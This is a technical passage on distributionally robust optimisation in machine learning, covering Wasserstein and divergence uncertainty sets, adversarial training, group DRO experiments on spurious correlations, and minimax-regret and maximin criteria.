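Gao and Kleywegt show that, with n training cases, if any worst-case distribution exists, at least one has no more than n + 1 points. In that distribution, each training case moves whole to one new place, except that one case may split between two. A modeller can therefore list which cases moved and where, and judge whether the changes are plausible.

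Sometimes no distribution attains the worst case. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an example with a single data point at 0 and a loss of max(0, z − 1). Moving a share 1/k of the mass to the point rk gives a distribution at type-1 Wasserstein distance r from the data, with an expected loss of r − 1/k. As k grows, a smaller probability falls on a more extreme outcome, and the expected loss approaches the worst-case risk of r without reaching it. According to Gao and Kleywegt, whether a worst case exists depends on how fast the loss grows far from the data. If the loss grows faster than the p-th power of the distance, the worst-case risk over a type-p ball is infinite at every positive radius.

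Gao and Kleywegt also describe the worst case when the loss is 1 in a failure region and 0 elsewhere. In the worst case, the safe points closest to the region move to its edge, in order of distance, until the budget runs out. The 0-1 loss of a classifier has this form if labels stay fixed. Suppose two classifiers each make errors on 10% of cases. The correctly classified inputs all lie 0.5 from the decision boundary for the first classifier and 0.1 for the second. At radius 0.02, the worst case moves another 4% of cases across the first boundary and 20% across the second, which raises the errors to 14% and 30%. The worst-case error over a divergence ball would be the same for both classifiers, because it depends only on their original error rates.

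### Comparison with divergence balls

Gao and Kleywegt illustrate the difference with photographs, which they summarise by how many pixels have each of 256 grey levels. The observed image comes from a device that loses contrast, so black pixels appear too light and white pixels too dark. Another candidate for the true image is much too dark to show detail. In KL divergence, the true image is further from the observed image (5.05) than the dark image is (2.33), so a KL ball large enough to contain the true image also contains the dark one. The type-1 Wasserstein distances are 30.7 for the true image and 84.0 for the dark one, so a transport ball can contain the true image without the dark one.

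The KL divergence compares the two images one grey level at a time and ignores how close the levels are. Some other divergences do let mass move to outcomes absent from the data, but Gao and Kleywegt note that the amount they allow does not depend on how extreme the new outcome is. Total variation, for example, equals the transport distance with a ground cost of 1 for every move, whatever its length.

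A transport ball suits the photographs because the device moved pixels by small amounts. When the proportions of existing groups change instead, a divergence may describe the shift better. Raising B's share from 20% to 40% requires a chi-square radius of 0.125 wherever B's cases lie. The transport cost is 0.08 in the running example, but it would be 0.8 if B's cases were at 4.05 instead of 0.45. A transport ball of radius 0.8 would also contain hospitals where every reading is 0.8 higher. A modeller who expects only the mix to change has no reason to guard against those hospitals.

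### Radius times steepness

The Lipschitz constant of a loss is the largest amount by which it can change per unit of distance. By a theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein, which the 2019 tutorial by Kuhn and colleagues sets out, the expected value of a loss with Lipschitz constant L differs between two distributions by at most L times their type-1 distance. It follows that

worst-case risk ≤ average loss + r × L.

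Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove that the two sides are equal if the loss is convex and outcomes can lie anywhere in the space. The slope of a convex loss gets arbitrarily close to its maximum, L, far from the data, so moving a little mass a long way raises the expected loss by almost L per unit of transport cost. If outcomes are confined to a smaller region, the formula is still an upper bound but may be too high.

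In the running example, the loss 2|z − t| has Lipschitz constant 2 for every forecast t, so a ball of radius r adds 2r to the worst-case risk of every forecast. ERM's choice of 0.05 therefore remains optimal at every radius. A ball of radius 0.33 is large enough to include the hospital at 0.46, and the worst-case risk of forecasting 0.05 is then 0.82, exactly the loss at that hospital. The ball does not protect against this loss, because the forecast stays at 0.05.

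Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn make the same observation about the newsvendor problem. They suggest it may explain why ERM performs surprisingly well in such problems.

The decision can change once outcomes are bounded. If z must lie between 0 and 1, the best forecast stays at 0.05 until the radius reaches 0.42, where its worst-case risk is 1. Beyond that radius the best forecast is 0.5, because its loss never exceeds 1. Robust optimisation gives the same forecast without any data.

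#### Regression and classification

In most prediction problems, the steepness of the loss does depend on the model. Take a linear regression that predicts y by θ·x and has absolute error |y − θ·x|. Suppose that only the inputs can move and that the ground cost is a norm ‖x − x′‖. Moving an input by d changes the prediction by θ·d, and the largest such change for moves of length 1 is the dual norm of θ, written ‖θ‖\*. The worst-case risk is then

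average absolute error + r × ‖θ‖\*.

This is ordinary regularised regression, and the radius sets the strength of the penalty. If the ground cost is the Euclidean distance, the penalty is the Euclidean norm of the coefficients. If the ground cost is the largest change in any one feature, the penalty is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, as in the lasso, which sets many coefficients to zero. Gao and Kleywegt obtain a similar norm penalty for decisions whose cost is linear in uncertain quantities.

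Squared error grows too fast for a type-1 ball, so the worst-case mean squared error is infinite unless θ is zero. With a type-2 ball, the root-mean-square error replaces the average absolute error, and the penalty is again r × ‖θ‖\*.

Logistic regression works the same way. For a label y of +1 or −1, its loss is log(1 + exp(−y θ·x)), which is convex in x and has Lipschitz constant ‖θ‖\*. If labels stay fixed, the worst-case risk over a type-1 ball is the average logistic loss plus r × ‖θ‖\*.

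The penalty does not depend on the training cases, so one bad record raises the worst-case risk much less than it does with a divergence ball. The mistyped record that roughly doubled the worst-case risk over the chi-square ball raises it only from 0.36 to about 0.37 over the optimal-transport ball with t = 0.05 and r = 0.1.

### Choosing the ground cost

The ground cost determines which shifts the ball covers, because the radius only limits the total transport cost. Changing the unit of one feature from metres to centimetres multiplies the cost of moving along it by a hundred unless the modeller adjusts the ground cost. A modeller can assign a low cost to changes in image brightness, which varies among scanners, and a high cost to changes in a patient's age, which hospitals record accurately. An infinite cost rules out a change. Gao and Kleywegt note that many of their results still hold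 if moving from one point to another has a higher cost than moving back.

In regression, the transport cost of moving each feature directly determines the penalty on the coefficients. Suppose that moving feature j by one unit adds wⱼ to the transport cost. The dual norm is then the largest value of |θⱼ|/wⱼ, so a coefficient of 10 on a feature with weight 10 has the same penalty as a coefficient of 1 on a feature with weight 1. The model therefore relies less on features with small weights. A modeller who has seen how much each feature varies among hospitals can use that variation to set the weights.

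The modeller must also decide whether labels may change. If flipping a label in logistic regression costs k, the worst-case risk becomes

minimum over λ ≥ ‖θ‖\* of λr + the average of [logistic lossᵢ + (mᵢ − λk)₊],

where mᵢ = yᵢ θ·xᵢ measures how confidently the model predicts the recorded label. The extra term affects only cases with mᵢ above λk, since flipping the label does the most harm where the model is most confident. As k grows, the term disappears and the norm penalty alone remains.

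A ball that forbids label changes still allows more than covariate shift, because an input keeps its label when it moves. If the scan of a patient with a disease moves to a region where the training data have only healthy patients, the chance of disease given a scan in that region changes. Small moves of this kind produce a local conditional shift. To cover a new diagnostic rule that relabels many patients without changing their scans, the modeller must set the transport cost of label changes low enough for the ball to include that relabelling.

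Li and Mao (2022), in *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out that at the same radius, a ball defined by a higher-order distance is smaller and stays closer to the data. With radius 0.1 in the running example, a type-1 ball includes a mix with 45% of its weight on B. A type-2 ball allows only about 26%, because squaring the distances penalises long moves more heavily. A type-∞ ball allows no increase in B's share, since no case can move more than 0.1 and A and B are 0.4 apart. All three still give a worst-case risk of 0.36 at t = 0.05, because each contains the distribution in which every case is 0.1 higher.

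Higher orders also exclude heavy-tailed distributions. A type-2 ball around the data contains no distribution with infinite variance, and a type-∞ ball contains only distributions with bounded outcomes. An investor may want a set that follows market data closely and still includes rare crashes. Li and Mao propose distances between type 1 and type ∞. These replace the average moving cost with another summary, such as CVaR, which depends only on the largest costs in the transport plan. The resulting inner problem is non-convex in general, but they show that many such problems reduce to convex programs.

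### Which problems have exact solutions

Previously, the standard method for transport balls was to search over a fixed number of points with non-convex optimisation, which took a lot of computation and might miss the true worst case. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn replace this search with a finite convex program when the loss is the maximum of K concave functions of the outcome z and the possible outcomes form a closed convex set. The inner problem for each of the n training cases then splits into K concave maximisations. Duality turns each maximisation into a few constraints, so the total number of constraints is proportional to nK.

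The robust problem becomes a linear program if the pieces of the loss are linear, the outcomes lie in a polytope, and the ground cost is either the sum of the absolute changes or the largest of them. This case covers absolute error, newsvendor costs and the CVaR of an investment portfolio. Increasing the radius to protect against larger shifts adds no variables or constraints.

When a cost is summed over several periods, the number of pieces in the total can grow exponentially. If the cost in each of 12 periods has two pieces, the total has 2¹², or 4,096. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn avoid this growth by also measuring distance as a sum over periods, so their program handles only 24 pieces for each training case.

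Other problems remain hard:

- For a smooth convex loss, such as the logistic loss, on a restricted set of outcomes, the inner problem maximises a convex function minus a cost. In general, only the upper bound from the Lipschitz formula is then easy to compute.
- In a two-stage problem, the decision-maker can respond after seeing the outcome, for example by rerouting deliveries. When the uncertain quantities appear in the constraints on that response, the number of linear pieces can grow exponentially.
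- For a fixed failure region, a linear program gives the worst-case probability of failure. If the decision also moves the region's boundary, as training a classifier does, finding the best decision is a non-convex problem.

An exact solution can still be very conservative. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn study an investor who minimises a weighted sum of the average and the CVaR of portfolio losses. For natural choices of the ball, the best portfolio approaches an equal division among all the assets as the radius grows, regardless of the return data.

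### Neural networks and adversarial training

The loss of a neural network is not convex in its inputs, so the exact programs above do not apply. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2018), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, fix the price λ instead of the radius and minimise

the average over i of max over z of [loss(z) − λc(z, zᵢ)].

Each training step moves a case by gradient ascent to increase its loss minus λ times the transport cost, then updates the network on the moved case. By the duality bound, the worst-case risk at any radius r is at most λr plus the minimised quantity. The bound is exact when r equals the average transport cost of the moves found, provided those moves are optimal.

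The penalty λ on moving cases must be large enough to make the inner problem easy to solve. If the ground cost is half the squared distance and the gradient of the loss has Lipschitz constant M with respect to the input, any λ above M makes the inner problem strictly concave, so gradient ascent finds its single maximum. The Lipschitz condition requires a smooth network, which rules out the common ReLU units because their slope jumps at zero. A large λ also limits how far cases move. A smaller λ lets the method train against larger shifts, but gradient ascent may stop short of the worst point, and the training loss may then understate the worst-case risk.

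Adversarial training is a standard defence against small, deliberate changes to a model's inputs. It replaces each training input with the worst one within a fixed distance r. This is DRO over a type-∞ ball with fixed labels, because such a ball lets every input move by up to r. The penalty method instead lets some inputs move further than others. It can move an input a long way if the loss rises steeply there, and leave another in place if moving it would raise the loss very little.

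In *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018) use the penalty method for domain generalisation from a single training environment. They alternate between training the network and creating new images. To create an image, they change a training image to raise the loss minus the moving cost, then add the result to the training data with its original label. After several rounds, the data contain images from invented environments.

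Volpi and colleagues measure distance in the network's last hidden layer instead of in pixels. An image's colours or texture can then change a great deal while the distance stays small, as long as the network represents the image similarly. But the network learned that representation from the original environment. If the representation already depends on a misleading background, changing the background produces a large distance, and the invented environments may leave out the shift that matters.

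### Smoothed transport

The worst case over a Wasserstein ball can consist of a few isolated points, which may be unrealistic for a continuous quantity such as blood pressure. Sinkhorn DRO, which Wang, Gao and Xie introduced in 2021, spreads the mass out by adding an entropy term to the cost of a transport plan. For each training case, this term is η times the KL divergence between the distribution of the case's destinations and a reference distribution ν, such as one spread evenly over the possible outcomes. If ν is continuous, the term is infinite for any plan that sends a case to a single point.

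The derivation of the dual follows the same steps as before, but a smooth average replaces each maximum. The worst-case risk is the minimum over λ of λr plus the average over training cases of

λη × log E_ν[exp((loss(z) − λc(z, zᵢ))/(λη))].

Points with a high loss net of transport cost contribute most to this expression, which approaches the maximum in the Wasserstein dual as η falls to zero. In the running example, if ν is uniform over the whole line and the ground cost is |z − z′|, the worst case for ERM's forecast replaces environment A's single value with a double-exponential distribution centred on 0.05.

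Smoothing also replaces the search for each case's worst point, which may be a hard non-convex problem, with an average over sampled destinations. With few samples, the logarithm of this average is biased low, so the method needs either many samples or a correction. The modeller also has to choose η and ν, and a poor choice of ν can give weight to implausible outcomes.

### Moving and reweighting together

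A new hospital may have both different machines and a different mix of patients. The uncertainty set in *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* (Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues, 2023) allows for both changes. Each case has a weight w as well as a position z. All weights start at 1, and a transport plan can change both the position and the weight, with a transport cost that depends on both. Each case's loss is multiplied by w, and the average weight must stay at 1.

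If the transport cost is infinite for any change in position and f(w) for a new weight w, the result is an f-divergence ball. If the cost is infinite for any change in weight, the result is an ordinary transport ball. The modeller can also add a conditional moment constraint, which requires the mass starting at each training case to have an average weight of 1. Blanchet and colleagues show that the framework also includes Sinkhorn DRO.

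A transport cost that puts finite penalties on both changing the weights of cases and moving their readings gives new uncertainty sets. Suppose 40% of a new hospital's cases are like those in B and all its readings are 0.01 too high. If the penalty is chi-square for weights and distance for movement, the new mix adds 0.125 and the higher readings add 0.01. The modeller can choose the two penalties separately, according to which kind of change is more likely.

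The framework needs its own duality theorem because a continuous nominal distribution turns the conditional constraint into infinitely many constraints. The general theorem of Blanchet and colleagues assumes a compact outcome space, which excludes unbounded quantities such as asset returns. They conjectured that the theorem fails without this assumption. Chen and Roth (2026) find other sufficient conditions in *Repair-Based Duality for Distributionally Robust Optimization via Conditional-Moment Optimal Transport*.

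Chen and Roth start from transport plans that slightly violate the constraints. They repair each plan by mixing it with a suitable reference plan, and show that the repair reduces the expected loss by an amount that vanishes as the violation does. This requires a limit on how much very large, rare losses contribute. They also give an example in which no such repair is possible and duality fails. The dual then still gives an upper bound, but the bound may exceed the true worst-case risk, making the decision more conservative than the set requires. Their theorem covers Wasserstein, f-divergence and Sinkhorn sets as special cases. It shows that the reformulation is correct, but not that combined sets perform better on real shifts.

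### Kernel distances

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two distributions is the largest difference between their expected values over a class of smooth functions. A kernel, which measures the similarity between pairs of points, defines the class and a norm that measures each function's roughness. The type-1 Wasserstein distance has the same form, but its class is the functions with Lipschitz constant at most 1. The worst-case risk over an MMD ball is therefore at most the average loss plus the radius times the kernel norm of the loss, as Staib and Jegelka (2019) discuss in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Generalization in Kernel Methods*. For a bounded kernel, the MMD between the empirical and true distributions shrinks at the rate n^(−1/2) in any dimension, whereas the Wasserstein distance shrinks much more slowly in high dimensions. But with the common Gaussian kernel,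 moving a share m of the mass changes the MMD by at most √2 × m, however far the mass moves. A ball of radius 0.1 therefore lets about 7% of the data move any distance, which makes the worst-case risk infinite in the running example on the whole line.

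## What does a mixture of training environments protect against?

A mixture set contains every weighted average of the training environments' distributions. It protects against any change in the environments' shares, including a target that consists of one environment alone. The distribution within each environment stays fixed, so if the environments are hospitals, the set leaves out changes in the kinds of patient a training hospital treats. It also leaves out any new hospital whose distribution is not a mixture of the training hospitals' distributions.

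Let P₁, …, Pₘ be the environments' distributions and Rᵢ(t) the expected loss of decision t under Pᵢ. A distribution in the set has the form Q = q₁P₁ + … + qₘPₘ, where the weights are non-negative and sum to one. Its expected loss is the same weighted average of the environment risks,

E_Q[loss(t, z)] = q₁R₁(t) + … + qₘRₘ(t) ≤ the largest Rᵢ(t),

and putting all the weight on the worst environment makes the two sides equal. The worst-case risk over infinitely many mixtures is therefore the largest of m numbers, and group DRO is training to minimise it.

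In the running example, the forecast t = 0.25 minimises the larger of the two environment risks, giving a loss of 0.4 on both A and B. A large chi-square ball gave the same forecast. Protecting against B alone raises the average training loss from 0.16 to 0.4. The modeller doesn't have to choose a radius, and B's 20% share of the data doesn't affect the forecast.

The two sets agree here only because all cases within each environment are identical. If they varied, the ball could give extra weight to the hardest cases in B, whereas a mixture set reweights all of B by a single factor. Using a single factor limits the damage from bad records. With 2,000 cases in B, the record mistyped as 45 moves the forecast only from 0.25 to about 0.26. If B had 20 cases, however, the same error would move it to 0.45.

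### Combining predictors from several sources

*Domain Adaptation with Multiple Sources* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2008) is an early analysis of unknown mixtures. The modeller has no labelled data and, for each of k sources, knows only the input distribution Dᵢ and a predictor hᵢ whose expected loss on that source is at most ε. This can happen in speech recognition, when a company keeps its models but discards the recordings. The task is to combine the k predictors into one that works on any mixture of the sources.

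Averaging the predictors can fail badly. Suppose one source contains only the input a, whose correct output is 1, and another contains only b, whose correct output is 0. One predictor always outputs 1 and the other always outputs 0, so each is perfect on its own source. Any weighted average of them outputs a constant s, which has an absolute error of 1 − s on a and s on b. Its expected absolute error on an equal mixture of the sources is therefore 1/2, whatever the weights.

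Mansour and colleagues instead let the weights depend on the input:

h(x) = [z₁D₁(x)h₁(x) + … + zₖDₖ(x)hₖ(x)] / [z₁D₁(x) + … + zₖDₖ(x)].

A predictor has more influence on inputs that are common in its own source. In the example, this rule makes no errors. Mansour and colleagues prove that, for any fixed labelling rule, some choice of the constants z₁, …, zₖ gives a loss of at most ε plus an arbitrarily small amount on every mixture.

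If the modeller knew the target's mixture weights and used them for z, then with a convex loss the combined predictor's loss on the target would be at most the weighted average of the k source losses, and so at most ε. For unknown weights, Mansour and colleagues use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that some z gives nearly the same loss on every source. The mixture with weights z then has this loss too, which is at most ε by the argument for known weights. The same bound holds for all other mixtures, since their losses are averages of the source losses.

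Brouwer's theorem proves that z exists but doesn't show how to find it, and equal weights guarantee only that the loss is at most kε. *Multiple-Source Adaptation for Regression Problems* (2017) gives an algorithm for finding z under squared loss. *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (2018) extends the theory to sources that differ in how outcomes depend on inputs. *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012) bounds the loss on targets outside the mixture set.

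The 2008 theorem describes a case where covering every mixture adds almost no loss. There, the sources share one labelling rule, and the input indicates which predictor to trust. The running example has no inputs, so a single forecast must serve both environments. Its worst-case risk cannot fall below 0.4, although separate forecasts for A and B would have no loss.

### Unknown mixes of clients

Federated learning trains one model on data kept on separate devices or servers, called clients. Standard training minimises the average loss over the pooled data, which gives more weight to clients with more data. *Agnostic Federated Learning* (Mohri, Sivek and Suresh, 2019) argues that the mix of clients in the pooled data may differ from the mix that later uses the model. For example, a phone might take part in training only when it is charging or connected to the internet. The paper proposes minimising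 the average loss on the mixture of clients where that loss is highest.

Even with unlimited data, pooled training can provably do worse on the worst mixture of clients than training for that mixture. In one example, there is a single input and two classes. Client 1's cases all belong to class 1, while client 2's are split equally between the two classes. With equal amounts of data from each client, the pooled model gives class 1 a probability of 3/4. Its cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class) is 0.29 on client 1 and 0.84 on client 2. A model trained for the worst mixture gives class 1 a probability of 1/2 and has a loss of 0.69 on both clients.

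The framework also lets the modeller restrict the mixture weights, but the modeller must then justify the limits, much as they would justify the radius of an uncertainty ball.

The largest risk is hard to estimate when there are many small clients. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) points out that the statistical guarantee depends on the smallest client's sample, and that a typical device has only a few hundred cases. When there are very many clients, Mohri and colleagues prefer to group them into clusters and treat each cluster as an environment.

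### The group DRO algorithm

The environments in a mixture set can also be groups defined by attributes. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, use such groups to deal with spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the label in most of the training data but fail elsewhere. If most photographs of waterbirds have water in the background, a classifier may learn to recognise the water. Sagawa and colleagues define one group for each combination of label and background, so waterbirds on land are a separate group. A classifier that relies on the background will have a high loss on that group.

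The algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group g, and these weights sum to one. It repeats four steps:

1. Draw a group g at random, then a training case from that group.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(η × the loss on that case), where η is a small step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Take a gradient step that lowers the loss on the case, with a length proportional to q_g.

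In the running example, suppose the weights start equal, the forecast is 0.05, η is 0.5 and the algorithm draws B. The loss is 0.8, so the algorithm multiplies B's weight by e^0.4, or about 1.49, and the weight becomes 0.60 after rescaling. The gradient step then raises the forecast. Once the forecast passes 0.25, A has the higher loss and its weight tends to grow, which pulls the forecast back down.

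For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the worst-case risk of the parameters averaged over T steps approaches the lowest achievable worst-case risk at the rate 1/√T. The bound grows slightly faster than the number of groups. They found that an earlier algorithm, which put its weight on the group with the worst average loss at each step, was unstable in some settings. Changing the weights gradually avoids this, and the run time stays within 5% of that of ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

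### Sagawa and colleagues' experiments

Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on three datasets with standard networks of the time, ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. The training groups were very uneven:

- Waterbirds has 4,795 bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds, and its smallest group is 56 waterbirds on land.
- CelebA has 162,770 photographs of celebrities. The task is to predict whether their hair is blond, and the smallest group is 1,387 blond men.
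- MultiNLI has 206,175 sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are more common in contradictions, and the smallest group is 1,521 pairs with such a word where one sentence follows from the other.

The table gives the test accuracy on the worst group, in per cent.

| Dataset | Training | ERM | Group DRO |
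|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty on parameters | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong penalty on parameters | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With early stopping, group DRO's average accuracy was about 1 to 3 points below ERM's. The table overstates group DRO's benefit over a well-tuned ERM model, because the settings that helped group DRO made ERM worse on both image datasets. When Sagawa and colleagues chose each method's settings by its worst-group accuracy on validation data, ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was still far below group DRO's, at 47.8% against 88.9%.

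### Why a perfect fit makes the set irrelevant

Under standard training, the networks classified almost every training case correctly. A model with zero loss on every training case has zero expected loss under every mixture of the groups, so it minimises both the average loss and the worst-case risk. The same is true for any set that only reweights the training cases, including every divergence ball around the empirical distribution. A transport ball can still make a difference, because it moves cases to places where the model may have a positive loss.

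Models can generalise poorly to rare groups even when they fit them in training. On CelebA, both methods had near-perfect training accuracy on blond men but only 41.1% test accuracy on the worst group. Strong regularisation or early stopping keeps the model from fitting every training example, so it must trade one group's loss against another's, and the uncertainty set determines how it does so.

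*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) proves a more general result for linear models with more parameters than training cases, and for very wide neural networks. It covers both fixed weights and weights that change during training, as in group DRO. *Contextures* (2025) restates the result as all these methods converging to the same parameters as ERM under suitable assumptions. The 2022 paper also shows that regularisation doesn't help unless it is strong enough to lower average training performance considerably.

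The reason is easiest to see for a linear model with squared loss. Each gradient step adds a multiple of a training input to the parameters, whatever weight that example has, so all the methods search among linear combinations of the training inputs. If these inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits every example.

The theorem describes the limit of long training, so it does not rule out a difference after a finite run. On Waterbirds, ERM and group DRO both reached 100% training accuracy, but their worst-group test accuracies were 60.0% and 76.9%.

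Even with strong regularisation, models generalise less well to small groups than to large ones. In the Waterbirds experiment, test accuracy was 15.4 points below training accuracy for the smallest group and 1.0 point below for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n_g to each group's training loss, where n_g is the number of cases in the group and C is a constant chosen on validation data. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

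### Is the worst case necessary?

A simpler approach gives every group the same total weight and minimises the average loss. Sagawa and colleagues found that this came close to group DRO on Waterbirds (88.0% against 91.4%), but did worse on CelebA (83.3% against 88.9%) and much worse on MultiNLI (64.8% against 77.7%).

For convex losses, there is always some set of weights under which the group DRO solution also minimises the weighted average, but other solutions with a higher worst-case risk may minimise it too. In the running example, with equal weights on A and B, every forecast from 0.05 to 0.45 has an average loss of 0.4. Equal weighting therefore allows 0.05 as well as 0.25, although 0.05 has twice the worst-case risk. For non-convex losses, suitable weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct an example where the group DRO solution has a worst-case risk of 0.6, while minimising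 any weighted average gives a worst-case risk of 1.

Balancing came much closer to group DRO once researchers tuned all the methods more thoroughly. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method, running each combination five times. They balanced the groups either by drawing from each with equal probability or by discarding data until every group was the size of the smallest. Their fourth dataset, CivilComments, contains online comments that the model must classify as toxic or not. The table again gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

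| Dataset | ERM | Equal sampling | Discarding data | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 79.7 | 84.3 | 85.6 | 86.9 |
| Waterbirds | 85.5 | 87.6 | 89.1 | 87.1 |
| MultiNLI | 67.6 | 69.6 | 68.9 | 78.0 |
| CivilComments | 61.3 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 69.9 |
| Average | 73.5 | 78.4 | 78.8 | 80.5 |

Group DRO's lead comes from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, the methods that use group labels did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, and discarding data had the highest average, at 82.2% compared with 81.3% for group DRO. Discarding data also made training about seven times faster. ERM reached 79.7% on CelebA, far above the 47.8% that Sagawa and colleagues reported, so differences in tuning probably account for much of the original gap.

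All these methods used group labels to choose their settings. Without such labels in the validation data, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points on average, depending on the method. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that an ERM network trained on Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the original test images and 93.7% when a plain grey background replaced the scenery. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background. They therefore retrained only this layer on a small held-out set with equal numbers from each group, a method they call deep feature reweighting.

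The comparison table in *SAGE* (2026) lists a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 92.9% for deep feature reweighting and 89.9% for group DRO. The two methods are nearly equal on CelebA, at 88.3% and 88.9%, although deep feature reweighting does not require group labels for the main training data.

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte et al., 2025) investigates why retraining the last layer on held-out data works. Retraining improved a great deal on ERM when the held-out set's groups were better balanced than the training set's, but did not improve on it when the group proportions were the same. Most of the benefit thus comes from changing the group proportions, as in simple balancing. The experiments did not support the initial hypothesis that retraining helps because the held-out cases are new to the network.

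Retraining the last layer cannot recover information that earlier layers have discarded. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) reports significant improvements from using features from all layers. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested methods with little data and very few minority cases, even for validation. Methods that use explanations of the model's predictions generally did better than both group DRO and deep feature reweighting. The most consistent one added training images altered to break the spurious correlation. The shortage of minority cases also made validation data unreliable for choosing settings, which is a problem for every method tuned this way.

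These studies support using group information, but they give only limited support to the worst-case objective. Its clearest advantage is on MultiNLI, where Sagawa and colleagues and Idrissi and colleagues both found that it performed much better than balancing the groups. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is less effective on MultiNLI because the negation words help the classifier in only a small proportion of cases.

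### Environments with unequal noise

The largest environment risk may be high because outcomes in that environment are hard to predict, in which case no model can reduce it much. Suppose the lowest attainable risks are 0.05 at hospital 1 and 0.70 at hospital 2, where the recorded diagnoses are unreliable. Model F has risks of 0.30 and 0.70 at the two hospitals, and model G has risks of 0.10 and 0.72. Group DRO selects F because its largest risk is 0.70, compared with 0.72 for G, even though F's risk at hospital 1 is three times G's.

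In *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, Agarwal and Zhang (2022) propose comparing regrets instead. A model's regret on a distribution is its risk minus the lowest risk that any model in the chosen class could attain there. F has regrets of 0.25 and 0, and G has regrets of 0.05 and 0.02, so minimax regret selects G because its largest regret is smaller.

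As with risk, the largest regret over a mixture set occurs at one of the environments. No single model can do better on a mixture than using the best model for each environment, so the lowest attainable risk on the mixture is at least the average of the environments' lowest risks. The regret on the mixture is therefore at most the average of the environments' regrets.

Mohri and colleagues' two-client example shows how much the criterion matters. Client 2's classes are as random as a coin toss, so no model can have a loss below 0.69 on it. The model trained for the worst mixture reaches this minimum by giving class 1 a probability of 0.5, but its regret on client 1 is 0.69, because a perfect prediction was possible there. The pooled model gives class 1 a probability of 0.75 and has regrets of 0.29 on client 1 and 0.14 on client 2. Minimax regret gives a probability of 0.8, much closer to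 the pooled model's than to the worst-mixture model's, and has a regret of 0.22 on both clients. In the running example, the best attainable risk is zero in both environments, so regret equals risk and the forecast stays at 0.25.

Agarwal and Zhang also prove that minimax regret can be easier to learn. If no case's weight in a target distribution is more than K times its weight in training, the worst-case regret of the learned model approaches the best possible value at the rate K/√n. For squared loss and a convex class of models, the rate improves to K/n, whereas the worst-case risk of the DRO solution cannot in general converge faster than 1/√n. Minimising worst-case regret takes more computation, because it also requires finding the best model for each target distribution.

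Regret can mislead when its benchmark is a specialised model. Agarwal and Zhang give an example with three models, here with a small constant set to 0.01:

| Model | Risk on environment 1 | Risk on environment 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Minimax regret selects model 2, which is 0.01 better than model 3 on environment 1 but 0.50 worse on environment 2. Group DRO selects model 3, which seems the better choice. The regrets on environment 1 are large only because model 1 has zero loss there, and model 1 is useless on environment 2. If model 1's low risk comes from overfitting, the benchmark used to calculate those regrets is also wrong.

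Regret also treats the best attainable risk as unavoidable, but that risk depends on the available inputs and the model class. Hospital 2's risk of 0.70 might come from an old scanner rather than random diagnoses. If the loss measures harm to patients, people at that hospital suffer all of the harm, not just the excess over the best attainable risk, so a modeller may have good reason to keep the worst-case risk as the criterion.

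### Maximin effects

For linear regression, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2014), in *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data*, remove the noise by using a simpler benchmark, the risk of always predicting zero. They assume that the outcome has mean zero and that the inputs have the same distribution in every environment. In an environment with coefficients b, the outcome is b·x plus noise. A model with coefficients β then lowers the mean squared error, relative to predicting zero, by

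V(β, b) = 2βᵀΣb − βᵀΣβ,

where Σ is the matrix of average products of the inputs. The noise cancels because it adds equally to both errors. The maximin effect is the β whose smallest V over the environments is as large as possible.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that this β is the point nearest the origin in the convex hull of the environments' coefficients, which is the set of all their weighted averages. The distance from the origin is √(βᵀΣβ). V is linear in b, so its minimum over the environments is also its minimum over the hull. V is also concave in β, so a minimax theorem lets us maximise over β before minimising over b. For a fixed b, the best β is b itself, and V equals bᵀΣb. The solution is therefore the b in the hull that minimises bᵀΣb.

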